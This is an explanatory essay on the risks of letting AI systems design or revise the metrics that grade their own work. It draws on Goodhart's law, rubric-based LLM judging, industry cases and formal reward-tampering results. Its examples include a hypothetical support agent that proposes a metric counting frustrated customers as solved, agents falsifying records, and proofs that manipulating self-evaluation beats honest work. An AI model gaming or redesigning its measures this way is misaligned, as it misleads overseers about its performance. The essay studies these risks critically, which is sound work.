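# Risks of letting AI systems redesign the metrics that organizations use to judge outcomes

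## What it means for an AI system to shape its own metric

A metric is a rule that turns observations into a number or grade for judging an outcome. A hospital counts readmissions, a school counts exam passes, and a software company counts the support requests it has solved. Organizations now ask AI systems to revise such rules and invent new ones, and some of the new rules then grade the work of the systems that helped write them. A system's work could then score well for the wrong reasons, even if nobody intended that. The new metric could also be better than the one people had before, since many metrics in use are crude.

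### Metrics, goals and Goodhart's law

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a metric that an organization has chosen as a main sign of success. A company whose AI agent answers customers' messages might choose the share of customers who confirm that their problem is solved. This KPI is a proxy for the company's underlying goal, which is to actually solve the problems. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalizes the distinction between a goal and its proxy. Each state of the world s has a true value G(s) to the decision-maker, who knows too little to act on G and so acts on a proxy M(s), for instance by accepting only states where M(s) reaches some threshold. The paper calls any such mapping from states to numbers a measure, and calls it a metric once someone uses it to make decisions.

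M often differs from G because M was chosen for convenience. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) writes that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important. For example, counting a programmer's lines of code is easier than judging how well the code performs. The count does little harm until something depends on it. Programmers then write long, repetitive code, as Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco note in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026).

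Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people or systems aim at it. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant identify four mechanisms behind the law.

- **Regressional.** If a metric equals the goal plus random noise, high scores owe something to the goal and something to luck. Where the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a case that scores ten points above average is on expectation only five points better. Every inexact metric has this problem.
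- **Extremal.** The proxy tracked the goal under ordinary conditions and fails under extreme ones, as a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits.
- **Causal.** Acting on the measurement changes the relationship behind it. A planner who fills a windy valley with windmills may slow the wind that made the valley attractive.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody with other aims responds to the metric. Manheim's classroom example fits here: a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, starts giving marks for questions, and gets questions that detract from learning.

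Only the adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own goals, and even that party need not be malicious, since the students only want good marks.

### Rewards, rubrics and LLM judges

In machine learning, a metric can also serve as a reward, a number that a training process uses to strengthen the behaviour that produced it. A chess program can receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An answer to a customer or a research report has no win or loss to score, so developers often grade it with a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria.

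*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) sets out a common scoring rule in which an answer scores w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ, where each v is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not, and the weights w add up to 1. For example, a hypothetical rubric for refund questions might give 0.5 for stating the deadline, 0.3 for linking the right form and 0.2 for a polite tone. A polite answer that links the form but omits the deadline scores 0.5. Swapping the weights for deadline and tone raises the same answer's score to 0.8.

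The grader that decides each v is usually an LLM judge, a large language model that grades the output of a model or a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of systems that take part in their own improvement, puts agreement between such judges and people at roughly 80%. It also lists known biases, including scoring long answers and the judge's own answers too high.

People can write the criteria, but this takes a lot of skilled labour, and developers increasingly give the job to a model. For ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions described in *Autorubric* (2026), master's and doctoral students wrote 931 yes-or-no criteria and weighted each from 1 to 3. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) instead prompts a language model to write five to ten weighted yes-or-no criteria, then instructs a model judge to follow them strictly. In that case, AI systems both write and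 apply the metric, and the resulting score may be used to train a model.

### Redesign, tampering and changed surroundings

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) writes a measurement of risk as r(S; J, E), where S is the state of the system, J is the evaluator and E is the environment in which the test takes place. The notation suits any metric, because a score depends on all three. Honest improvement changes S, and so does ordinary reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a metric in ways that do not serve the underlying goal. A support agent that badgers customers until they click "solved" is hacking a fixed metric. Volkswagen's engineers did much the same when they wrote software that recognized an emissions test and altered the car's performance until the test was over, without changing the test itself.

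A system shapes its metric when its behaviour changes J or E, and there are three ways for that to happen.

An AI system can take part in metric redesign, an open change to what the organization measures, how it computes the result or how it weights the parts. For example, the agent proposes new weights for the refund rubric and a manager accepts them. Redesign is often the right thing to do, since an organization that forbade it would be stuck with its bad metrics. Metrics also go stale as people and systems adapt, which is why Manheim recommends scheduled reviews and the article in Issues in Science and Technology proposes that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone revalidates it.

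Tampering changes the measuring process itself: the scoring code, the records or the grader. Manheim and Garrabrant give the human example of a teacher who alters test scores, which doesn't improve learning and makes the scores useless as evidence of it. A support agent that marks open tickets as solved in the company's database is also tampering. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* distinguishes tampering from exploiting gaps in a score, and other researchers have built formal models of tampering.

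A system's behaviour can also change the users or data it encounters, which can change its score even if the rule and the records stay intact. This is called auto-induced shift. If a support agent is bad enough at hard questions, customers stop bringing it those questions, so next month's tickets are easier and the share of solved tickets rises. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) treats deployment as an intervention because a system's results on earlier test data do not predict how it will perform in a setting it alters.

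An AI system can shape its own metric without intending to. Training strengthens behaviour that raised the score, whatever the reason it did so, and a buggy clean-up script can delete complaint records that a metric counts. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) classifies self-modification independently by what the system changes, with its evaluation criterion as the deepest target, and by whether an internal representation of the change helps bring it about. The paper calls a modification "blind" if the system has no such representation, and even a change to the criterion can be blind. A metric distorted by accident is as misleading as one distorted on purpose, but intent would still matter in practice, because a system that aimed at a favourable metric could look for one whose flaw reviewers would miss.

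### Metrics for other people's work, and the closed loop

AI systems often design metrics for work other than their own. *AutoMetrics* (2025) presents a tool that starts from a task description and fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback. It generates candidate criteria, adds existing metrics that seem relevant, and uses regression to combine them to predict human feedback. In *Litmus* (2026), one model designs metrics for the components of an AI application, and a second acts as an adversarial critic that must pass, reject or flag each one. The critic checks, for example, whether a metric can return a meaningless value. A bad metric from either tool is a nuisance, but there is no particular reason to expect its errors to favour the tool.

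In a closed loop, an AI system helps design a metric that people then apply to its own work, so its blind spots affect both the work and the grading. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes how this happens in models that grade their own answers during training. The model's errors as writer and as grader are correlated, and a reward tied to its confidence is highest for the mistakes it is most confident about. The survey calls this a self-confirming loop and notes that "it needs no adversary".

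Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a mild case in its February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, could in this way influence the tools meant to measure it. It did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence of dangerous and coherent aims of that kind. It also warned that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. When a person approves a change to scoring code without understanding it, the change is open only in a formal sense, which blurs the line between redesign and tampering.

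Whether a loop is closed depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Koch makes the general point that a model, a model together with its training algorithm, and a whole automated pipeline are three different objects of analysis. If one copy of a model writes the rubric and another answers customers, an organization chart shows two systems. But their errors may be nearly as correlated as if they were one system, and that correlation is what matters when deciding whether to trust the score.

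To stay reliable, such a loop needs an outside anchor, a source of judgement about results that the graded system cannot change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which an evaluator and a set of skills evolved together. Without the evaluation anchors, a metric for generated reports passed almost everything. A separate score for the skills still rose, so the system may well have been improving, but the report metric could no longer show whether it was.

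### A support agent proposes a KPI

In a hypothetical example, a company's AI agent handles 1,000 support tickets a month. After each ticket, the customer can press a button to confirm that the problem is solved, and 620 do. Managers find the button clumsy and ask the agent for a better metric. The agent proposes counting a ticket as solved if the customer sends no further message within 48 hours. Under this rule, 810 of the same 1,000 tickets count as solved.

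Assume that the 620 confirmations are exactly the solved cases. The month then looks like this:

| | No message within 48 hours | Wrote back | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solved | 570 | 50 | 620 |
| Not solved | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

The KPI has risen from 62% to 81%, although the agent handled no ticket differently. In the notation above, only J has changed. The new rule stops counting 50 solved cases toward the KPI, in which customers wrote back to say thank you or to ask about something else, and starts counting 240 cases in which customers gave up.

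The proposal looks reasonable to the managers because they do not have the row labels. They know that 240 customers neither pressed the button nor wrote again, and would naturally assume that these people were satisfied but didn't bother to click, as is true of many real customers. The agent can add, truthfully, that the new rule needs no effort from anyone, covers every ticket and agrees with the old one in 92% of confirmed cases (570 of 620). The managers can verify that last figure from their own records, but it covers only confirmed cases. They need to know how many of all the silent customers had their problem solved, which is 570 of 810, or 70%, and they cannot work that out from the records.

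The damage grows once the company starts using the new KPI to make decisions. Of the 140 customers who wrote back with their problem unsolved, better answers might solve the problem for 40, who would then not write back. This would raise the KPI to 850 and the number of solved problems to 660. Hiding the link to human staff might make 40 of the same customers give up, which would also raise the KPI to 850 but leave solved problems at 620. The new KPI rises by the same amount in both cases, which the old one would not have done, so a redesign made without bad intent has created an opportunity for reward hacking later.

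An honest analyst with the same records could have made the same proposal, and firms in the industry already use similar metrics. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the software company Intercom charges clients $0.99 for each conversation that its support agent, Fin, resolves. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer affirms it and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help, which includes customers who leave out of frustration. Intercom limits this error by deducting the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation and by not charging when Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person. Under the pricing that its competitor Zendesk introduced in August 2024, a chatbot conversation can count as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation also finds the bot's response relevant, so the bill depends partly on an automated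 judgment.

In a post on Intercom's forum, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a client calls a customer's silence "not a very safe indicator" of resolution and asks the company to report how many people open a new conversation within a set time. That count would include customers who return with the same problem under a new ticket, but in the invented example it would still miss anyone among the 240 who never came back.

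## How organizations use AI to design metrics: surveys and company cases

In spring 2023, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked managers around the world how their companies use AI to measure performance. Schrage, Kiron and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of Strategic Measurement*, analysed 3,043 responses and interviewed 17 executives. They found that 34% of the organizations used AI to create new key performance indicators (KPIs). Nine in ten managers at these organizations agreed that AI had improved their KPIs. Managers at these organizations also reported various benefits more often than other managers did.

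| Reported benefit | Organizations that create KPIs with AI | Other organizations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Greater efficiency | 56% | 24% |
| Better prediction of future performance | 45% | 13% |
| More collaboration between employees | 44% | 11% |
| Greater financial benefit | 34% | 11% |
| Incentives in line with objectives | 29% | 6% |

Schrage and colleagues conclude that smarter KPIs lead to better outcomes, but the figures only show a correlation. A company needs money, analysts and orderly data before it can build KPIs this way, and such a company would probably do well anyway. Few struggling companies would take on a project like the one at the spirits maker Pernod Ricard. It needed three years of weekly sales data, almost 80% of which was outside the company, as Candelon, Chu and colleagues report in *How AI-enabled KPIs can help leaders align their companies* (2023).

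The answers are also self-reported, which is a particular problem here because managers judge efficiency partly by their KPIs. If the support company from the earlier example had taken the survey after adopting the 48-hour rule, its managers would have seen resolutions rise from 62% to 81% and could have answered in good faith that AI had improved both the KPI and the results. Nobody independently measured the new KPIs. The managers' own answers are also a reason for some caution. If 90% of the group thought their KPIs had improved and 34% reported greater financial benefit, then at least 56% thought their KPIs had improved but did not report greater financial benefit, though some of those benefits may have been slow to arrive.

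BCG sponsored the study and employs three of its five lead authors, and Candelon and colleagues disclose that some of the featured companies are past or current BCG clients. I would not discard the figures for that reason, but they are best read as a record of what managers believed in 2023, before AI agents were doing much of anyone's work.

### How an algorithm finds a metric

Most of the AI in the study is statistical modelling of company records. Schrage and colleagues divide the data for such a model into strategic outcomes (such as revenue), operational drivers that the company can influence (such as prices), and contextual factors that it cannot (such as government regulation). The algorithm searches for a function that takes the drivers and contextual factors as inputs and closely approximates the outcomes across many past cases. The inputs with the most weight in that function are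 candidates for new KPIs, and so is the function itself.

Tokopedia, an Indonesian online marketplace, used the number and value of transactions as its outcome variable, Y. The drivers included how reliably merchants filled orders and how many products they offered, and the context included merchants' locations and how often people searched for their goods. The result was a single score for merchant quality, which Tokopedia uses to direct customers to good merchants and to help weak ones improve.

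In this procedure, people choose the outcome, Y, and the algorithm only determines what stands in for it. This protects against a self-serving metric but doesn't guarantee a good one. The stated aim is to understand causes, but a model can predict an outcome very well from things that don't cause it.

A medical case in the study illustrates the difference. Researchers working with Region Halland Health System in Sweden trained an algorithm to estimate a patient's risk of sudden cardiac death within a year from an electrocardiogram. Their records included death certificates, and few outcomes seem harder to manipulate than death. Schrage and colleagues suggest that a doctor could treat the score like a KPI and watch how it changes after the patient starts a drug such as a beta blocker. But the algorithm learned which heart traces tend to precede death. A drug might change the trace without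 changing the risk, and the score would then fall even though the patient was in as much danger as before. This is the causal mechanism in Manheim and Garrabrant's account of Goodhart's law, and it can arise even when the algorithm is not deceptive and the outcome variable is perfect.

### Wayfair, Maersk and Google

The furniture retailer Wayfair used to count a lost sale on a particular item, such as a sofa, as a loss to the company. It then found from its data that 50% to 60% of the time, the customer had bought something else in the same product category. Wayfair now also calculates how many sales it keeps within the category when prices change.

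Wayfair's redesign resembles the 48-hour rule in turning apparent failures into successes overnight, since 500 to 600 of every 1,000 lost sofa sales stop counting as losses to the company. But Wayfair's managers could check the reclassified cases, because a customer who buys a different sofa leaves a paid order in the company's records, unlike a customer who gives up on a support agent. The managers also chose the final outcome, which was sales for the whole company, and they use the new metric to judge pricing decisions, not the software that found the pattern. However, Wayfair also uses the insight to improve its product recommendations. If it came to judge its recommendation software on category retention, the software could score well by steering people to cheap substitutes.

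The shipping company Maersk had to choose between two metrics that people already understood: how fast a port loads and unloads, and how reliably ships and trucks leave on schedule. According to Candelon and colleagues, port managers argued for speed because it would raise throughput, even though it required more equipment. Maersk's data team used AI to compare the effects across the whole network and favored reliability, because rushing at one port caused bottlenecks at others.

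The port managers were arguing about a metric for their own ports, so they are the study's closest example of a graded system that helps decide how it is graded. I don't know whether they were protecting themselves, since a port manager would naturally want a fast port. The AI analysis was useful partly because it included costs outside any one port. Maersk chose the final outcome, which was the network's performance.

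The evidence that reliability was the better choice is weaker than it appears. Maersk tested both approaches in its own model, so the data team's conclusion depended on the company's assumptions about how delays spread. Candelon and colleagues also report more on-time arrivals and lower costs. The lower costs are more persuasive because the new KPI rewards something close to on-time arrivals, but neither publication gives a figure for them.

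At Google, an expensive advertising channel kept underperforming, and analysts and statisticians had already tried to find out why. Avinash Kaushik, who then led global strategic analytics at Google, recalls the case in MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Is Helping Companies Redefine, Not Just Improve, Performance*. His team used a classification tree, a model that splits past cases with a series of questions until the cases in each group have mostly the same result. One surprising predictor was the share of ad showings in which a person both saw and heard the full ad. A campaign had a chance of succeeding only if that share was above a certain level. Kaushik says performance rose by 30 points within six months of the team's acting on the results, though the article does not say what the points measure.

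Kaushik calls the algorithm "unsupervised", and so does *How to transform legacy KPI practices*, Vereckey's summary of the study for MIT Sloan. The term normally describes methods that look for patterns without a target. A classification tree needs a target, because it can't separate good campaigns from bad until somebody has labelled them. So people at Google must have decided what success meant, and the tree found an indicator of it. That indicator was then used to grade campaigns and, indirectly, the marketers who ran them. Marketers who aim to raise it could do so with shorter ads or ads that nobody can skip, whether or not those ads sell anything.

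None of these cases is a closed loop. They support the claim that AI can find better metrics than the ones executives were using, at least when people choose the outcome and can observe it. They are much weaker evidence for letting an AI system propose the outcome as well.

Schrage and colleagues come close to doing that in an appendix. "With tongue only slightly in cheek", they asked ChatGPT to imagine famous marketers and technologists reinventing customer lifetime value, a KPI for what a customer is worth over the whole relationship with a company. The results include an "Emotional Connection Index" and a "Lifestyle Integration Index", both drawing on social media. Neither comes with a formula or an outcome it should predict, so there's no way yet to test either. A language model can produce dozens of such proposals in a minute, so the limiting step is checking them.

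### Continual revision and "KPIs for KPIs"

Schrage and colleagues conclude from Goodhart's law that if targets spoil metrics, a company should make improving the metrics themselves a target and keep revising them. The law could also be read as an argument against a programme of better KPIs, since people will aim at the new ones too.

Their best example is from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks relied on value at risk, a measure of potential losses in normal market conditions, and did not adjust it as subprime mortgages and credit default swaps took up more of their portfolios. In some cases it understated potential losses by orders of magnitude. A serious review of the metric might have caught that. Revising a metric makes sense when it has not kept up with changing conditions.

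Revising metrics is a limited remedy for gaming, because a new metric only helps if it tracks the underlying goal more closely than the old one, and somebody has to establish that every time. Frequent revision also makes results hard to compare over the years and gives whoever proposes the metrics repeated chances to pick a flattering one. If "KPI improvement" itself becomes a target, Goodhart's law should apply to it too. The survey counted managers who agreed that their team had improved its KPIs, and managers can easily agree to that when the team is under pressure to show it.

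Schrage and colleagues propose "KPIs for KPIs", second-level measures that could assess how reliable, useful and valuable each KPI is, with an executive group in charge. Schneider Electric, a French energy technology company, already has a performance management office that oversees its KPIs. Candelon and colleagues write that the company put this office in its governance team to keep it neutral, but the 2024 report places it in the data team. If the data team also builds the KPIs, the office would be overseeing its own team's work.

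Second-level KPIs can miss a metric's errors. The support agent's proposed 48-hour rule passes four sensible ones: everyone who computes it gets the same answer, it covers every ticket, it agrees with 92% of the confirmed cases, and managers would find it useful. Yet it still counts 240 failures as successes. All four KPIs draw on the same records, which don't show which silent customers gave up, and a third level that used those records would fail in the same way. If the company phoned a random sample of the silent customers, it would learn that about 30% still had their problem.

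So the regress stops only when somebody checks the metric against an outside anchor. Adding levels does no good by itself.

Wayfair's chief technology officer, Fiona Tan, describes a simpler arrangement in which the company checks narrow KPIs against broad "macro" ones. Pushing warranties may raise profit on warranties while customers buy fewer items, so the company also tracks loyalty and long-term customer value. This seems sensible to me as long as the broad KPI doesn't change. But long-term customer value is more or less the KPI that Schrage and colleagues asked ChatGPT to reinvent. A company that lets AI revise its top measure along with the ones beneath it needs something else to check them against, such as how much customers later spend.

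### Closed loops inside AI companies

AI companies now publish measures of how much their own models contribute to building the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal this contribution and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in research, in which Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

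Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, sets out measures of how well people oversee AI agents, where computing power goes, and the amount of AI research and development that AI performs. Its headline estimate is that Claude led about 26% of this research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

A Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks. A separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation on a scale from AL0, where AI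 plays no part, to AL5, where it needs no human. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. No task reached AL5, though more than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI.

Claude gathered the evidence about Claude's work, and another Claude graded it. The scale came from the research group Epoch AI, where Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed a new way to track research automation. A separate judge model protects against one careless run, but not against blind spots the models share or the bias of LLM judges towards their own output.

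A constant bias can't easily explain the rise from under 1% in February to 26%, because it would have inflated the February figure too. A growing bias could explain some of the rise. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents now take part in Slack conversations and schedule meetings. If agents write a growing share of the documents that Claude uses to reconstruct who did what, the evidence may increasingly reflect their account of the work, even if no one intends it. I think the large rise is real, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

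Anthropic's main response to such doubts is a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, who would monitor measures like these with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluation non-profit METR has already done some of this work. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse response options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still accepted the low-risk conclusion, based on other evidence that included its own tests.

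By November the dispute was about how fast AI research was progressing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This threshold is also a metric, and Anthropic wrote it. It requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes from the published evidence that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The company had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it.

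In its wider investigation, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, though not with certainty. This estimate supports the direction of Anthropic's index with evidence that does not depend on Claude's ratings alone. But readers can't check much of that evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to keep it from other AI developers.

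People who agree on how much AI raises productivity may still disagree about how much it speeds up overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood guesses that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough. A fourfold gain is therefore far from the company's threshold under Anthropic's conversion but close to it under Redwood's. A company that chooses the conversion has considerable influence over when it crosses its own threshold, even if every input is accurate.

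In an interview published on November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), which reports his remarks, links that help to a faster launch schedule as well.

Kavukcuoglu's statement is hard to compare with Anthropic's 26% because he described results, while Anthropic estimated a share of the work. AI could do much more of the work at a lab without speeding it up much if the lab's pace depends on something else, such as computing power. Each company chooses what to report about itself, so the public can't easily compare labs.

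### What the companies propose to count

OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. That month, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". The paper defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI thus set the target, defined it and judged the result. It also warned, against its own interest, that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its figures for code and experiments.

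OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), sorts the measures into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include how much staff use agents and how that use compares with the cost of human labour. The outputs are lines of code changed, research experiments and an OpenAI version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Lines of code were already a poor measure of programmers, and agents can produce them with very little effort. The number of experiments has a similar weakness, since a lab can run more without learning more.

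Anthropic's employment study has some more reliable measures. Wilmers and colleagues count the hours that interactive agents work, which outnumbered employees' hours six to one by August 2026, but they also look at sales closed per representative. A sale needs a customer who agrees to pay, so an agent can't produce one just by working longer. However, growing demand for Anthropic's models could also raise sales per representative. The researchers found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools, but demand may have risen over the same months.

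The study also found that reading everything their agents produce would take even non-technical employees half their working week. Anthropic's oversight figures reflect the same shortage of attention. According to IT之家, a real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. A separate system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most bad behaviour, and it is impossible to tell which without knowing how many harmful actions there were to catch.

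Computing power is easier for outsiders to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But compute is an input rather than an outcome, and Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less of it than training does, so safety's share of compute is a poor guide to the effort spent on safety.

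Outside tests of finished work avoid several of these problems. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 trial in which Epoch gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models that rank highest on its capabilities index.

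## When a system gains by altering its own measure: formal results

Mathematical models can show whether an AI system would gain by changing the measure of its own work, at least for an idealized agent that always takes the actions that bring it the most reward. None of the surveys or company cases can show this. In the models, reward stands in for the metric, so the question is when such an agent scores higher by changing the metric than by doing the task.

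### Tracing the routes to a higher score

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to analyze when a system gains by altering its own measure. A diagram has a square for each decision the agent makes, a diamond for each reward, and a circle for anything else that matters. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can gain by influencing something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward.

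In the diagram for the support agent in the earlier example, one path runs from the agent's answers through the customers' problems to the KPI, and a second runs from its proposals through the rule in force to the KPI. The absence of the second path would prove that the agent has no incentive to change the rule. Its presence shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow does not show the size of an effect. For example, the agent would gain nothing by changing the rule if it already gave full marks for everything.

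Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the function if it replaces its manufacturer's update with its own. A self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination tampers with the input, as would the support agent if it marked open tickets as solved.

An openly proposed KPI also changes the function. Whether it counts as tampering depends on what the users assumed when they let the agent influence the rule. If the managers assumed the agent would tell them what it knew about silent customers, and it withheld that information, the redesign is tampering even though they approved it. Nobody can derive those assumptions from the mathematics, so somebody has to write them down.

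The paper's running example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds. Each object in the area earns +1 or −1, depending on two settings that the agent can flip by standing on certain squares. The settings start out wrong, with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1, but the user corrects them if the agent passes by. Under the correct settings, one diamond earns 1, and adding two rocks lowers the total to −1. With both settings at +1, the same three objects earn 3. The optimal standard agent therefore sets both to +1 and collects everything.

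### Judging plans by the current rule

One remedy is to have the agent score every imagined future with the reward function in force when it plans. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A standard agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θₜ is the reward function at that time. With this remedy, an agent planning at time k would instead maximize the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

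The standard support agent counts 620 solved tickets under the button and 810 under the 48-hour rule, so it gains 190 if managers adopt the rule. An agent that uses the button to count in both cases gets 620 whether or not managers adopt the rule.

If an agent takes into account that changing its rule will change its later actions, it has a reason to protect the present rule, good or bad. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though its later actions would still follow the present rule has no reason to seek or resist a change, so it walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. An organization that expects to revise its metrics would want this second design, although the first gives better protection against accidental changes.

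Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy does not make the rule a good one. Once managers adopt the 48-hour rule, for whatever reason, it becomes the current rule, and the agent can gain 40 tickets by hiding the link to human staff.

A more serious problem for organizations is the assumption that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. KPIs are rarely private, because managers act on them. Suppose a reported 81% persuades the company to send the agent 2,000 tickets a month instead of 1,000. At the same quality of work, customers would press the button 1,240 times. Even an agent that judges by the old button count would then gain from the new rule.

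Falsified inputs need a different remedy. If the agent marks open tickets as solved, the current rule counts them as solved. Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs, since an agent that has falsified a record can still represent the ticket as open. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it did the task. The support agent's records never reveal whether it solved a silent customer's problem.

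Another design scores the agent by the rule users would have adopted if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. For a KPI, that rule would be the metric managers would have chosen without the agent's advice. The agent then gains nothing by steering the managers, but the company also loses the benefit of any good metric that only the agent would have thought of.

### When manipulation always wins

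Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simple result about agents that can manipulate their own measurements. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof makes three assumptions:

- Manipulation always yields an expected reward of 1.
- Honest work yields at most r, which is below 1.
- The agent can manipulate in every state.

Manipulating now is therefore worth at least 1 − r more than working honestly now. Let γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, be the discount factor by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Manipulating forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), and nothing can be worth more. An agent that works honestly once receives at most r now and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, so the difference is at least 1 − r.

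With r = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, manipulating forever is worth 10. One round of honest work followed by manipulation is worth at most 9.8, and honest work forever at most 8. The minimum advantage of 0.2 is the same for any γ, so changing the agent's patience does not remove the incentive to manipulate. Making the agent better at its job does not remove it either, unless its honest work becomes perfect. A model rewarded with the grade it gives itself meets all three assumptions, and Africa and Ting test that arrangement on two small language models.

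The argument fails if a human must approve the new metric. If the manipulating action is "adopt the new metric", the agent can no longer take it in every state. If the action is "propose the new metric", the agent can still take it in every state, but the action is no longer certain to yield 1.

An agent can still do better by proposing a flawed metric than by working honestly, even if managers must approve the change. Suppose that honest work yields 0.8 per round and that managers approve a flawed proposal with probability p. Approval yields 1 in this round and every later one, while rejection yields 0 for this round, after which the agent returns to honest work. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, proposing is worth 10p + 7.2(1 − p), compared with 8 for honest work, so the agent gains by proposing whenever p is above about 29%. If approval lasted only one round, p would have to exceed 80%.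 But if the agent still receives 0.8 in a round when its proposal is rejected, any chance of approval is enough. Penalizing rejected proposals would weaken this incentive, but it would also discourage honest proposals that might be rejected.

The probability p need not stay fixed. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models an agent that divides a budget between doing its work and weakening the evaluation, so manipulation leaves less for the work and is not always the better choice. The paper also assumes that an evaluation's effective coverage never grows, and may shrink, as the agent becomes more capable, because complex outputs are harder to check. Better tools for reviewers could offset this, but if the assumption holds, a review that catches most bad metrics today may catch fewer later, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

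Training an agent on the managers' verdicts creates a further problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) analyses an agent that tells an evaluator whether some code is correct and receives feedback based on the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every "robustly capable" agent (roughly, one that scores well across the training conditions) reports what the evaluator believes instead of the truth. Managers who take silence for satisfaction make this kind of predictable mistake. By the same logic, rewarding an agent for each approved KPI would teach it which metrics managers believe in.

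### Whose preferences count?

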